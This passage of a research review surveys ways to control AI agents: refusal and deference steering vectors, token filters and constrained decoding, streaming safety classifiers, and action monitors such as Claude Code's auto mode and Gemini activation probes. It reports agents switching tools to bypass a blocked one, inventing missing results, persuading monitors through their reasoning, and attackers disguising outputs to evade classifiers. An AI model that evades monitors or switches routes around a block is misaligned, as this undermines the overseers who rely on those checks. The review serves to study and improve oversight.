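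Steering in the middle layers could raise or lower abstention, and random vectors had no effect. In one example, the user asks when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. The unsteered model gives a confident wrong answer. When steered with the ambiguity vector, it notes in its reasoning that there are several laws and asks which one the user means.

Adding the vectors also made the model abstain more often on questions it should have answered. Itai and colleagues used a judge model to check only whether a response abstained, not whether it was correct or helpful.

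Steering abstention for one reason also affected abstention for other reasons. The ambiguity vector changed abstention on missing knowledge but not on harmful requests, while the missing-knowledge and harm vectors each changed all three kinds. Subtracting the harm vector made the model invent an actress for a film role when its earlier output had been that it did not know. A developer who reduces needless refusals this way may also get an agent that guesses instead of asking.

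The vectors' overlap explains little of this. At the layers where they worked best, their cosine similarities were between 0.09 and 0.19. A step of 16 units along the missing-knowledge vector would move the model's activations only about 3 units along the harm vector. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so it cannot explain why the harm vector affects ambiguous questions but the ambiguity vector does not affect harmful ones. Later layers must treat the two changes differently.

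### Refusal steering from chat to agents

Researchers usually choose a steering vector's strength in chat, with short prompts and no tools. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) tested whether the same strength has the same effect in a ReAct agent. Pinto steered refusal at every token position in six models, at many strengths, and reprocessed the whole history on each turn.

An earlier paper by Pinto had summarized transfer as a ratio:

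T = (effect in the agent) / (effect in chat)

By this measure, an agent scaffold seemed to amplify the vector in some models and weaken it in others. The new experiments show that T depends on the steering strength. All five curves that Pinto could score had a T above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For steering towards refusal, T fell from 10.05 to 0.84 over the range of strengths in Qwen2.5-7B and rose from 0.07 to 1.11 in Llama-3.1-8B.

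This happens when the curve that relates strength to effect shifts sideways. If the agent starts to respond at a lower strength than the chat model, T is large there, because the chat model has barely changed. At high strengths both have changed almost completely, and T is near 1. Pinto therefore compares the strengths at which steering reaches half its full effect. When steering towards refusal, these were:

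| Model | Chat | Agent | Agent relative to chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |

(The units differ between models, so only the ratios are comparable.)

A strength that suits Qwen2.5-7B in chat would be too high in the agent, and one that suits Llama would be too low. The evidence that the required strength can rise in the agent is weaker, because it comes only from Llama and loses statistical significance under a stricter rule for which strengths to include. Pinto also checked whether a change in the residual stream's norm could explain the shifts. The norm was 9% to 14% smaller in the agent, which makes the same vector relatively stronger, but this would lower the required strength in every model, and in Llama it rose.

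An agent's own text may also matter, as it did when Yang and colleagues steered refusal in a reasoning model.

An intervention at a suitable strength may still change behavior in the wrong way. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, both as plain chat and with tools available. They used fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls. Some of the rules concern authorization directly, such as one that detects a missing approval number.

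They then computed a refusal direction from the chat prompts. With tools available, the activation along it was lower in four of the five models, and a low value predicted unsafe calls in all five (AUROC 0.76 to 0.86). To test whether it also controlled them, they restored the activation along this direction to its level in the matching chat prompt:

| Model | Requests refused in chat | Refused in chat, but unsafe call with tools | Unsafe calls prevented by restoring the level | Unsafe calls replaced by safe ones |
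|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 24% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 20% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 13% | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 90% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 34% | 6% |

In every model, most of the prevented calls were not replaced by safer ones. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. Stronger steering had the same limitation. In Qwen3-14B, the highest strength that kept the output coherent reduced unsafe calls from 54% to 24%, but also lowered tool use on harmless requests from 66% to 48%. A gentler setting in Mistral-7B reduced unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without lowering tool use on harmless requests.

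Compared with a neutral prompt, system prompts that stressed safety reduced the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe calls from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 37% to 11% in Llama. With these prompts, the share in Qwen3-14B was still 39%.

The requests with tools also used different wording and named specific tools, so Gupta and colleagues cannot tell how much of the drop in refusals came from the tools themselves.

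A direction found in chat is therefore a reasonable starting point for steering an agent, but its strength needs to be set again in the agent and its effect checked on the agent's actions. Deference calls for even more caution, because refusal is better studied and already transfers unevenly, and Yap's deference vector, derived from single prompts, made his agent ask fewer questions. Pinto steered every position, and Coalson and colleagues steered the end of the user's message, so neither result shows what steering only the generated tokens would do.

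### Useful and needless questions

An agent that asks more may have become better at noticing when a question is needed, or simply quicker to ask. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, separate these possibilities for the decision to act, with two measures from signal-detection theory:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

H is the rate at which the model acts when it should, and F is the rate at which it acts when it should not. The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. Sensitivity measures how well the model tells the two kinds of case apart. A high criterion means the model is reluctant to act.

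The same formulas work for asking. Suppose the price-list agent receives 100 requests, and half of them need a question. It asks in 40 of the 50 that need one and in 10 of the other 50. Its sensitivity is 1.68 and its criterion is 0. A vector then raises the criterion to 0.84 and leaves sensitivity unchanged. The agent now asks in 25 of the cases that need a question and in about 2 of the others:

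| Agent | Useful questions | Needless questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Steered, same sensitivity | 25 | 2 | 27 |
| Asking at random | 13 or 14 | 13 or 14 | 27 |

The last two agents ask equally often, so counting questions does not distinguish them, even though one of them cannot tell when a question is needed.

Dong and colleagues steered five models on When2Call, where acting means calling a tool and asking the user is one of the ways not to act:

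| Model | Calls, unsteered | Calls, steered | Criterion, unsteered | Criterion, steered | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 60% | −0.18 | −0.32 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.01 | +0.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.59 | +0.2 |
| Mistral-24B | 37% | 55% | 0.39 | −0.13 | −3.2 |
| Phi-4 | 57% | 59% | −0.30 | −0.33 | −3.8 |

Steering made all five models more willing to call tools (a shift in criterion) but did not significantly change their ability to recognize when to call one (sensitivity). Accuracy fell in the two models that were already too willing, and in Mistral-24B, which went from too reluctant to slightly too willing.

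Most deference vectors may do this too. Yap's autonomy vector eliminated most of his agent's questions, but we can't tell from the totals whether the few that remained were the ones that mattered. If the vector only moved the criterion, the agent lost useful questions along with needless ones. That could still be worthwhile for an agent that asks far too much, but harmful for one that already asks too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that earlier tests found asking too little to be common, citing one in which agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking and another in which ten models all asked for clarification too rarely.

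Measuring both quantities requires scenarios where the right choice is known. *AgentAbstain* pairs each case where the agent should hold back with a variant where it should act. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) covers requests for permission. Under its instructions, a model that supervises background agents should involve a human only when a step is risky (for example, destructive, costly or hard to reverse) and let routine, reversible steps proceed.

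For the price-list agent, a suitable pair would be the original request and one that specifies the date of the exchange rate. A vector has improved the agent's deference if the agent asks for the date only when the request omits it, but has just made it ask more if it asks in both cases.

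## Filters and inserted text that change the tokens themselves

Steering tries to change which tool the model favors, so it can fail when the prompt strongly favors another. An output filter acts after the model has scored the possible next tokens. The server changes those scores or rules out some tokens before it draws one, so a filter that forbids ask_user works even on a prompt that leads the agent to ask in 99% of runs. Software can also insert tokens into the response, so that the model has to continue from text it did not generate.

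### Masking a tool's name

Suppose the price-list agent has opened a tool call and is about to write the tool's name. For simplicity, let each name be a single token. The model gives ask_user a score of 2, web_search a score of 1 and code_execute a score of 0, and the server turns these scores into probabilities:

P(tool) = exp(score) / (sum of exp(score) over all the tools)

The three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Masking a tool sets its score to minus infinity, which makes its exponential zero. A gentler filter subtracts a fixed amount from the score:

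| Filter | ask_user | web_search | code_execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| code_execute masked | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| ask_user lowered by 2 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| ask_user masked | 0% | 73% | 27% |

The effect of the gentler filter, lowering a tool's score, depends on how strongly the agent already favors that tool. If the prompt had given ask_user a score of 7, lowering it by 2 would reduce its probability only from 99.7% to 97.6%. Masking ask_user would still split the calls 73% to 27% between the other two tools.

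Tool names often span several tokens, and masking tokens one at a time can distort which tool the agent calls. Suppose the agent would call file_write in 89% of runs, ask_user in 10% and file_read in 1%, and the developer forbids file_write. Both file tools start with the same token, which the server still has to allow because file_read is permitted. The model writes that token in 90% of runs, and then file_read is the only way to continue. The agent therefore calls file_read in 90% of runs, whereas keeping the original 10-to-1 ratio between ask_user and file_read would give it only 9%.

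*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls this kind of masking myopic because it checks only whether the next token breaks a rule. Other methods are meant to preserve the model's relative probabilities over whole outputs, but they can only approximate them because exact sampling is intractable.

### Grammars and tool settings

Servers use the same operation to enforce a format such as JSON, a standard notation for data. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, traced the steps in SGLang, an open-source server:

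1. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields that the output must contain.
2. The server compiles the schema into a finite-state machine, which tracks what may come next, given the output so far.
3. Before each token, the machine determines which tokens are allowed, and the server sets the scores of all others to minus infinity.
4. The server draws one of the allowed tokens, and the machine moves to its next state.

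A server can control tool calls in the same way. It can force a call by allowing only the marker that opens one, or limit which tools the agent can call by allowing only certain names after that marker. To forbid calls, it has to mask the marker throughout the response, because if it masked the marker only at the first token, the agent could write a sentence and then open a call. In OpenAI-compatible interfaces, developers control this through the tool_choice parameter, whose "required" setting forces a call.

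A developer could instead delete a tool from the prompt, which changes what the agent is inclined to do as well as what it can do. In a long conversation, however, the server must then process the history again. A mask can change from turn to turn without this reprocessing.

Filters can also block tool calls by accident. Li and colleagues noticed that an agent in commercial use stopped calling tools when its replies had to fit a JSON schema. They then ran seven models on tasks that required outside information, five times per condition. Every model called a tool in every run without a schema, but the six open-weight models never called one when a schema was imposed. GPT-5.4-mini, the only closed model, still called tools in every run.

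The Qwen models' tool calls open with an angle bracket, but a JSON object has to open with a brace, so the mask rules out the call at the first token. Neither setting tool_choice to "required" nor fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples helped, because the mask acts after the model has computed its scores. The six models included Nemotron 3 Super, a hybrid with Mamba layers. A filter works the same way whether the model keeps its disposition in a recurrent state or a KV cache.

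Li and colleagues restored the calls by running the model twice instead of once, first with tools and no schema, then with the schema and no tools. Calls returned to 100%, and every final reply still fitted the schema.

### What a constraint costs

A constraint can restrict how the model writes an answer or which answers it can give. For the first kind, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking cannot make a correct answer less likely, provided that the constraint allows it and that the prompt and reasoning stay the same. The constrained probability of an answer y is

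P′(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ Z₂ … Zₙ)

where Zₜ is the share of probability that the model gave to allowed tokens at step t. Each Zₜ is at most 1, so the division can only raise the probability of an allowed answer. In the example with code_execute masked, Z is 0.91, and web_search rises from 24% to 27%.

The theorem guarantees that a filter that allows the right answer won't make it less likely, but wrong answers can still gain more probability. When the developer forbids file_write, ask_user stays at 10% while file_read rises from 1% to 90%. If the filter forbids ask_user when asking is the right action, the chance of a correct action falls to zero.

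Measurements of the cost of format constraints disagree:

- Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and reasoning fixed in a puzzle about the last letters of words. Constraining the answer raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points in six Qwen models.
- Lee and colleagues found that asking for a format lowered the accuracy of open-weight models by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it by another 1.6.
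- *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that asking for JSON cost almost nothing on grade-school mathematics. Enforcing it cost 1.2 points in Qwen3-8B, 4.4 in gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Part of the disagreement may come from when the constraint starts. The mathematics test ran with reasoning switched off. A model asked for JSON can still work through the problem before it writes the object, but an enforced grammar may make it start with the object. Nguyen and colleagues' proof assumes that the reasoning is already complete. A developer can satisfy that assumption by leaving the reasoning unconstrained and applying the filter only once the agent starts a tool call.

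*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a different kind of loss. Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 requests into calendar entries, and 91.5% were correct when the prompt asked for JSON, but only 48.0% were correct when the server enforced the schema. Every entry in both conditions was valid. Nearly all of the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. If the schema had accepted the entries exactly as the model wrote them without enforcement, enforcing it would have left them unchanged. So either the schema ruled out some valid way of writing them, such as a different order of fields, or the two conditions differed in another respect. Because the incorrect entries were valid, a parser would have passed them to the calendar without raising an error.

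Constrained decoding can also be slow. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that small models took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long with it as with an optimized prompt. The delay must depend heavily on the software, since in Ray's calendar test constrained decoding added only 0.06 seconds to a baseline of 1.63 seconds.

### Restricting which tools the model can name

Restricting an agent to a list of tool names is a constraint of the second kind, because it determines which answers are possible. Janghoon Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, measured its effect on 200 pairs of cases. Each pair combined the same request with two different lists of ten tools, only one of which included a suitable tool. The model was supposed to answer "None" when given the other list.

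He compared free answers of up to 256 tokens, answers cut off after the first line, and one-line answers restricted to the ten names and "None". The filter thus always left the model free to decline. From free to restricted answers, accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Model | Language of the request | No suitable tool | Suitable tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | −29.5 | +17.0 |
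| Qwen3-0.6B | Korean | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | English | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Korean | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | English | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Korean | +1.5 | +62.7 |

The models became better at naming a suitable tool and mostly worse at declining when there was none. In the terms Dong and colleagues use for steering, the filter lowered the criterion for acting. Much of the improvement came from making the answers readable. For the largest model in English, cutting the answer to one line accounted for 53.7 points of the 59.6-point gain, and the mask for the other 5.9. The mask also corrected 698 cases in which a one-line answer should have declined but did not, though in 545 of them the unmasked model had given no readable answer.

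Lee tested only small models on a single server, and the effect may be smaller in larger models. The result matters for deference because adding ask_user to the list of permitted tools may not be enough to keep an agent asking questions. Lee's models had "None" on their list and still chose it less often when it was correct.

Forcing the agent to ask has the opposite problem. If a developer always names ask_user as the required function, the agent asks even when no question is needed. To improve deference, a filter has to distinguish cases that need a question from those that don't, and a fixed rule over tool names can't do that.

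### Classifiers that stop a response midway

A streaming classifier could supply such a condition. It scores the response as the model writes it and stops the response when the score crosses a threshold. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one called Qwen3Guard-Stream. It is a separate language model with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters that reads each token as it appears and rates the text as safe, controversial or unsafe. It raises a flag only after two suspicious tokens in a row, so that a single odd token doesn't stop the response.

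To train the classifier, the team had to find the token at which each harmful response became harmful. They cut the responses after each token and sampled continuations, much as Merrill and Srivastava did to find when a model commits. A token qualified if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another language model classified the text so far as unsafe. The second condition excludes tokens where harm is likely but the model has not yet written it, so the classifier learns to recognize harmful text rather than the decision that leads to it.

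On English responses, the 4-billion-parameter version of the classifier had an average F1 score of 81.8 out of 100, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. A version of the same size that waits for the complete response scored 83.7. Both averages are somewhat inflated because they use the better of two settings on each benchmark. In about 86% of 813 responses, the first flag fell in the sentence that human readers had marked as the first harmful one. When the output also included the model's reasoning, the classifier detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in only 66.8% of cases.

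Qwen Team also connected the classifier to CARE. After an alarm, CARE deletes the most recent text and lets the model try again, up to five times. It holds back 40 tokens so that it can delete them before the user sees them. Qwen Team reports large improvements in safety for Qwen3-4B, a transformer. In a hybrid model, such a deletion would require a saved copy of the recurrent state.

Anthropic's newer classifiers read the model's activations as well. The original system, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38% and added 23.7% to the computing cost. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a replacement with two stages. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout its response, and a running average smooths its scores. If the average crosses a threshold, a second model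 reads the whole exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × second model

The system ran on real traffic in December 2025 with blocking turned off. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. It used 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation of classifiers. In about 198,000 attempts to break through, testers found one serious vulnerability, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation. The size of the improvement is uncertain because testers found only one serious vulnerability in the new system.

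The second stage reads the prompt along with the response because attackers had learned to disguise the output. They might have the model call chemicals "food flavourings", which looks harmless to a classifier that sees only the response. A classifier for deference would need to see the prompt too, since deleting a file is a breach only if the user didn't ask for it.

Neither system's published tests cover tool calls. The Qwen Team tested conversations and reasoning, and Cunningham and colleagues tested requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

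False alarms accumulate over a long run. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes the usual rule, under which a response counts as unsafe if the classifier flags it at any point. If a classifier wrongly stops 0.05% of exchanges and these errors are independent, it will interrupt about 10% of runs with 200 exchanges.

A classifier's delay may do less harm in an agent than in a chat, where the user reads each word as it arrives. A tool call has no effect until it is complete, so a classifier that lags by 100 tokens can still stop a long script. A short call to delete a file could run before the classifier catches up, unless the server holds the call until then, in which case the classifier does the same job as a monitor that reviews complete calls.

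### Inserted text

Software can add a sentence to an agent's reasoning instead of stopping the agent. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) does this and reports significant improvements in following instructions, prioritizing the right instruction when several apply, and safety. For the price-list agent, the software might begin the reasoning with "I should check whether the request leaves anything open."

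The model processes inserted tokens much as it does a prompt. It computes keys, values and recurrent updates for them in every layer, and the server can run a whole inserted sentence through in a single pass. An insertion during decoding is in effect another short prefill, and the next token depends on it. The insertion can therefore change the agent's disposition from that point on, even if the original prompt had determined that disposition until then. Inserted text consists of ordinary tokens, so it also avoids decode-only steering's need for a vector that suits the middle of a response.

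*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts text that has no content of its own, the short header that announces the assistant's turn in a chat model's template. This header normally comes at the end of the prompt. When it is inserted again partway through a response, the text before it also includes what the model has written so far. Activations at the repeated header clearly separated harmful responses from harmless ones, and the separation grew as the response progressed, while activations at the last generated token remained mixed. According to the paper, inserting headers during generation can halt a harmful response at any depth.

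This contrast fits the view that the early dip in Esakkiraja and colleagues' readings came from the probe's position and not from indecision.

An inserted sentence may work only because it interrupts the model, regardless of its content. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret "some" and "or", includes a suitable control for this. It inserts a sentence about the speaker's intention at the start or end of the reasoning and compares it with two sentences of equal length, one about working carefully and one about strict logical meaning. A test on agents could similarly compare a reminder to consult the user with an equally long reminder to work carefully.

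It is unclear where in the reasoning text is best inserted. If a sentence is inserted early, the model has plenty of time to abandon it, as Qwen3.5-4B did with the swapped candidates in Han and colleagues' puzzles. A later insertion may come after the model has committed, when changes to the reasoning have less effect. None of these experiments measured whether an agent asked its user questions more often or at better moments.

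### When the agent has another way

A filter changes an agent's action but not its disposition, so a blocked agent may pursue the same end with another tool. If a developer forbids web_search, the price-list agent can call code_execute with a script that downloads the exchange rate from the same website, and the tool log would show no forbidden calls.

The closest evidence that agents switch tools when one is blocked comes from steering, where the model in one of Wu and colleagues' examples used the substituted tool to look for the same information. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the schema ruled out every tool, so the blocked models could not switch and replaced the missing results with text. GPT-OSS-20B returned empty lists, and Qwen3.5-122B filled a field with the words "Simulated Web Search Results". Some outputs stated that a search was needed, but no search followed. These cases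 show that blocking a call doesn't remove the need for its result. None of these experiments blocked one tool, left another with the same effect available, and counted how often the agent switched.

Developers can respond by restricting effects instead of tool names. A rule against network access covers web_search and any script that tries to reach the internet. Codex's settings for file permissions and network access work this way. But a token filter cannot enforce such a rule reliably, because harmless-looking code can open a connection when it runs, so the environment that runs the script has to block the connection.

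The case for restricting effects rests on this reasoning because none of these studies compares the two kinds of rule. An experimenter could give an agent tasks that need current data, forbid web_search in all of them and, in half of them, also block scripts from accessing the network. The share of runs in which the agent still obtains the data would show how often it switches tools and how much the wider rule prevents.

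Even blocking all network access would not stop the agent from inventing an exchange rate, because that requires no permission. A developer who blocks a tool should therefore leave the agent a legitimate alternative, such as asking the user for the rate, and check that the agent uses it.

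## Monitors that check actions before they run: test results and deployment reports

An output filter acts while the model is still writing, but a monitor can wait until the agent has written a complete tool call and compare the call with the user's request before letting software run it. This check works no matter how early the model decided on the call.

The effect of a monitor's verdict depends on how the developer has set the software to respond. Suppose the price-list agent converts the prices and then tries to email the new list to every customer. If the monitor only logs that the user didn't authorize this, the customers still get the email.

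### Responses to an alarm

If the monitor blocks the call, the agent stays within what the user authorized, at least for this action, regardless of its own tendencies. But the monitor does this without asking the user, so a mistaken block stops an email that the user wanted sent.

When the software blocks an action, it can also return an explanation, which becomes part of the next prompt and may change what the agent is inclined to do. The agent may ask the user about the email, give up on it, or look for another way to send it. If it asks, it has chosen to defer to the user, though the explanation influenced that choice.

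Only two responses leave the decision to the user no matter how the agent is inclined to act. The software can show the user the proposed email and wait for an answer, or it can pause the whole run until the user has reviewed it. Pausing the run also delays harmless work, but it suits problems that arise from a series of actions. Both responses require someone to be available to answer.

Forced questions also lose their value when users stop reading them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless, but it does mean that an agent can ask constantly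 while its user decides very little.

### Actions, reasoning and activations

Anthropic and OpenAI chose different inputs for their monitors. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning, its other messages, or tool results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that if the classifier read the agent's reasoning and messages, the agent could persuade it to approve a call, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. Tool results can also contain injected instructions.

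Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs to the classifier. When the classifier also read the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of actions that went beyond what users wanted. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest such actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

OpenAI's monitors do read the reasoning, and *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The two positions are compatible, because some violations show in the action and others only in the reasoning. A monitor can detect from the user's request and the email command alone that the price-list agent is about to exceed its instructions. But if the agent runs a script with a remembered exchange rate and plans to present it as today's rate, the script looks harmless,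 and the plan may appear only in the reasoning.

A monitor can also read activations with a probe, which takes little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. Yap proposed monitoring prefill for unusual behaviour but did not test it. Yap also suggests using this monitoring to detect that somebody has tampered with an agent by steering it.

A monitor can use a direction that predicts what an agent will do, even if the direction doesn't influence the agent. Yap's risk direction failed as a steering vector but could still be useful in a monitor, although he would have to retrain the probe on what agents did instead of the kind of prompt they received. Prefill readings have a more basic limit, because they can show that an agent is likely to ask but not which runs from the same prompt will be exceptions. Russinovich's probes at the end of the prompt also failed to detect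 that an agent would later write a manipulated argument into a legitimate call. A monitor can use a prefill probe to select runs for closer checking, but it still has to check the call itself.

Tampering should be easier to detect if it affects how the model processes the prompt. Yap's tool-use vector at strength 3 was 12.8 times the typical size of the activations at its layer, so a probe at that layer or a later one would probably pick up something unusual. But decode-only steering leaves the first prefill unchanged, so a monitor that reads only that prefill would miss it. As Yap points out, anyone who can steer the model also controls the server. They could presumably switch off the monitor.

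### Activation probes on Gemini's prompts

Google DeepMind already uses probes on prompts to monitor users rather than agents. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash at one middle layer. The probes do not check tool calls, but the results are relevant to agents because they show how very long text affects a probe's performance.

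A simple probe scores every token and takes the average:

score = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ) / n

Suppose a probe scores ten consecutive attack tokens at 5 and all other tokens at 0. The average score is 0.5 in a 100-token prompt but about 0.00006 in a 900,000-token prompt, so averaging over the whole prompt can miss a short attack. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose a probe that takes a weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average, which is 5 for both prompts. However, a longer prompt gives harmless text more chances to score high somewhere, and one probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

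They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and tested them on several kinds of text, including harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For comparison, they also gave the prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash with an instruction to classify them:

| Monitor | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
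|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 43.39% |
| Window probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% |

The window probe mostly solves the length problem. It still misses a quarter of the attacks that build over several turns and more than 40% of those that another model disguised as part of a story. An agent's run resembles the multi-turn case because its purpose may become clear only after many steps.

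The main table in Kramár and colleagues' paper gives one of their probes a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although they write that this probe outperformed all the language models. The stronger argument for probes is their cost, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of running a language model on the same prompt. They also tried sending Flash only the prompts on which the probe was uncertain, about 8%. This combination had a slightly lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlapped.

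They set the threshold by weighting a false alarm on an unrelated prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare in ordinary traffic. This balance matters even more for agents, since a single task can require hundreds of separate verdicts.

### False alarms over a long task

If a monitor wrongly flags a share f of harmless calls, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task with n harmless calls is

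1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless calls and its errors are independent, it would interrupt 63% of harmless 200-call tasks at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). In practice the errors probably cluster, because a monitor that misreads the user's request may flag every call that follows from it. Fewer tasks would then have a false alarm, but those tasks would have more of them.

Most alarms are also wrong when harmful calls are rare. Suppose 1 call in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 80% of these, with the same false-alarm rate of 0.5%. In 100,000 calls, the numbers are:

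| Type of call | Calls | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 80 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | about 500 |

Only 80 of about 580 alarms (14%) are correct. A user who receives six wrong alarms for every right one may soon approve everything by reflex. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor's false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08% without the monitor missing more harmful calls.

How many false alarms a developer can accept depends on what happens after the monitor flags an action. A false alarm may lead to one extra attempt if the monitor sends the agent an explanation, but may waste hours of working time if it pauses the agent at night.

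### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode uses this less demanding response first. It doesn't check calls that only read information or edit files inside the user's project. Most other calls, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which in Anthropic's original design is Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a fixed set of instructions. The classifier first outputs a single token and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags the call, it processes the same material again with written reasoning.

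The classifier has to decide whether the user authorized the action, not merely whether the action would help with the task. Anything the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, the request "Convert these prices to euros" would not authorize an email to customers.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or stops if it is running without a user interface. Until then, the agent can try other actions or choose to ask the user itself.

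Anthropic reports these error rates from its own tests:

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked | Unauthorized actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column is based on 10,000 calls by Anthropic employees, the second on 52 actions from real sessions, and the third on 1,000 generated cases. The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. Because the second column covers only 52 actions, the true miss rate for unauthorized actions could be between about 9% and 30%.

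In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It might treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one, or a vague request as permission for a drastic step. These errors directly affect how well auto mode can enforce deference. Anthropic tried to correct them by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

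If all 200 calls in a task went through the classifier, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would produce at least one wrong block in 55% of tasks, again assuming independent errors. The share of sessions with a block is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is useful unless someone also checks how many of the blocks were correct. In *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, Vorwerck (2026) cites such a share as evidence of usefulness: about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto contained a blocked call. At a 0.4% false-alarm rate, false alarms alone would produce that share if each session had 26 checked calls.

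### Auto mode compared with human approval

Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on several subscription plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. It based the August decision partly on a study with 1,053 paid testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment, and a research company replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous could run, because only the displayed text changed.)

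The testers rejected the dangerous command in 13.6% of sessions, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 commands that auto mode would have allowed, so a human check on top of auto mode would have added almost no protection. Their attention also faded, and the share of dangerous commands they rejected fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

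The testers had none of their own code at risk, so developers at work may be more careful. The study also used clearly dangerous commands, whereas auto mode's known weakness is cases where it is unclear whether the user consented. The 89% is hard to interpret without a matching false-alarm rate, which Anthropic doesn't give for this study.

How many harmful actions auto mode misses depends heavily on the test:

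| Test | Missed by auto mode |
|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks from Apollo Research | 12%, then 7% after changes to the classifier |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the study with testers | 11% |
| Real unauthorized actions | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous permission scenarios | 81% |

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, kept some of its attacks secret from Anthropic and used them to retest the classifier after Anthropic changed it. The changed classifier caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen.

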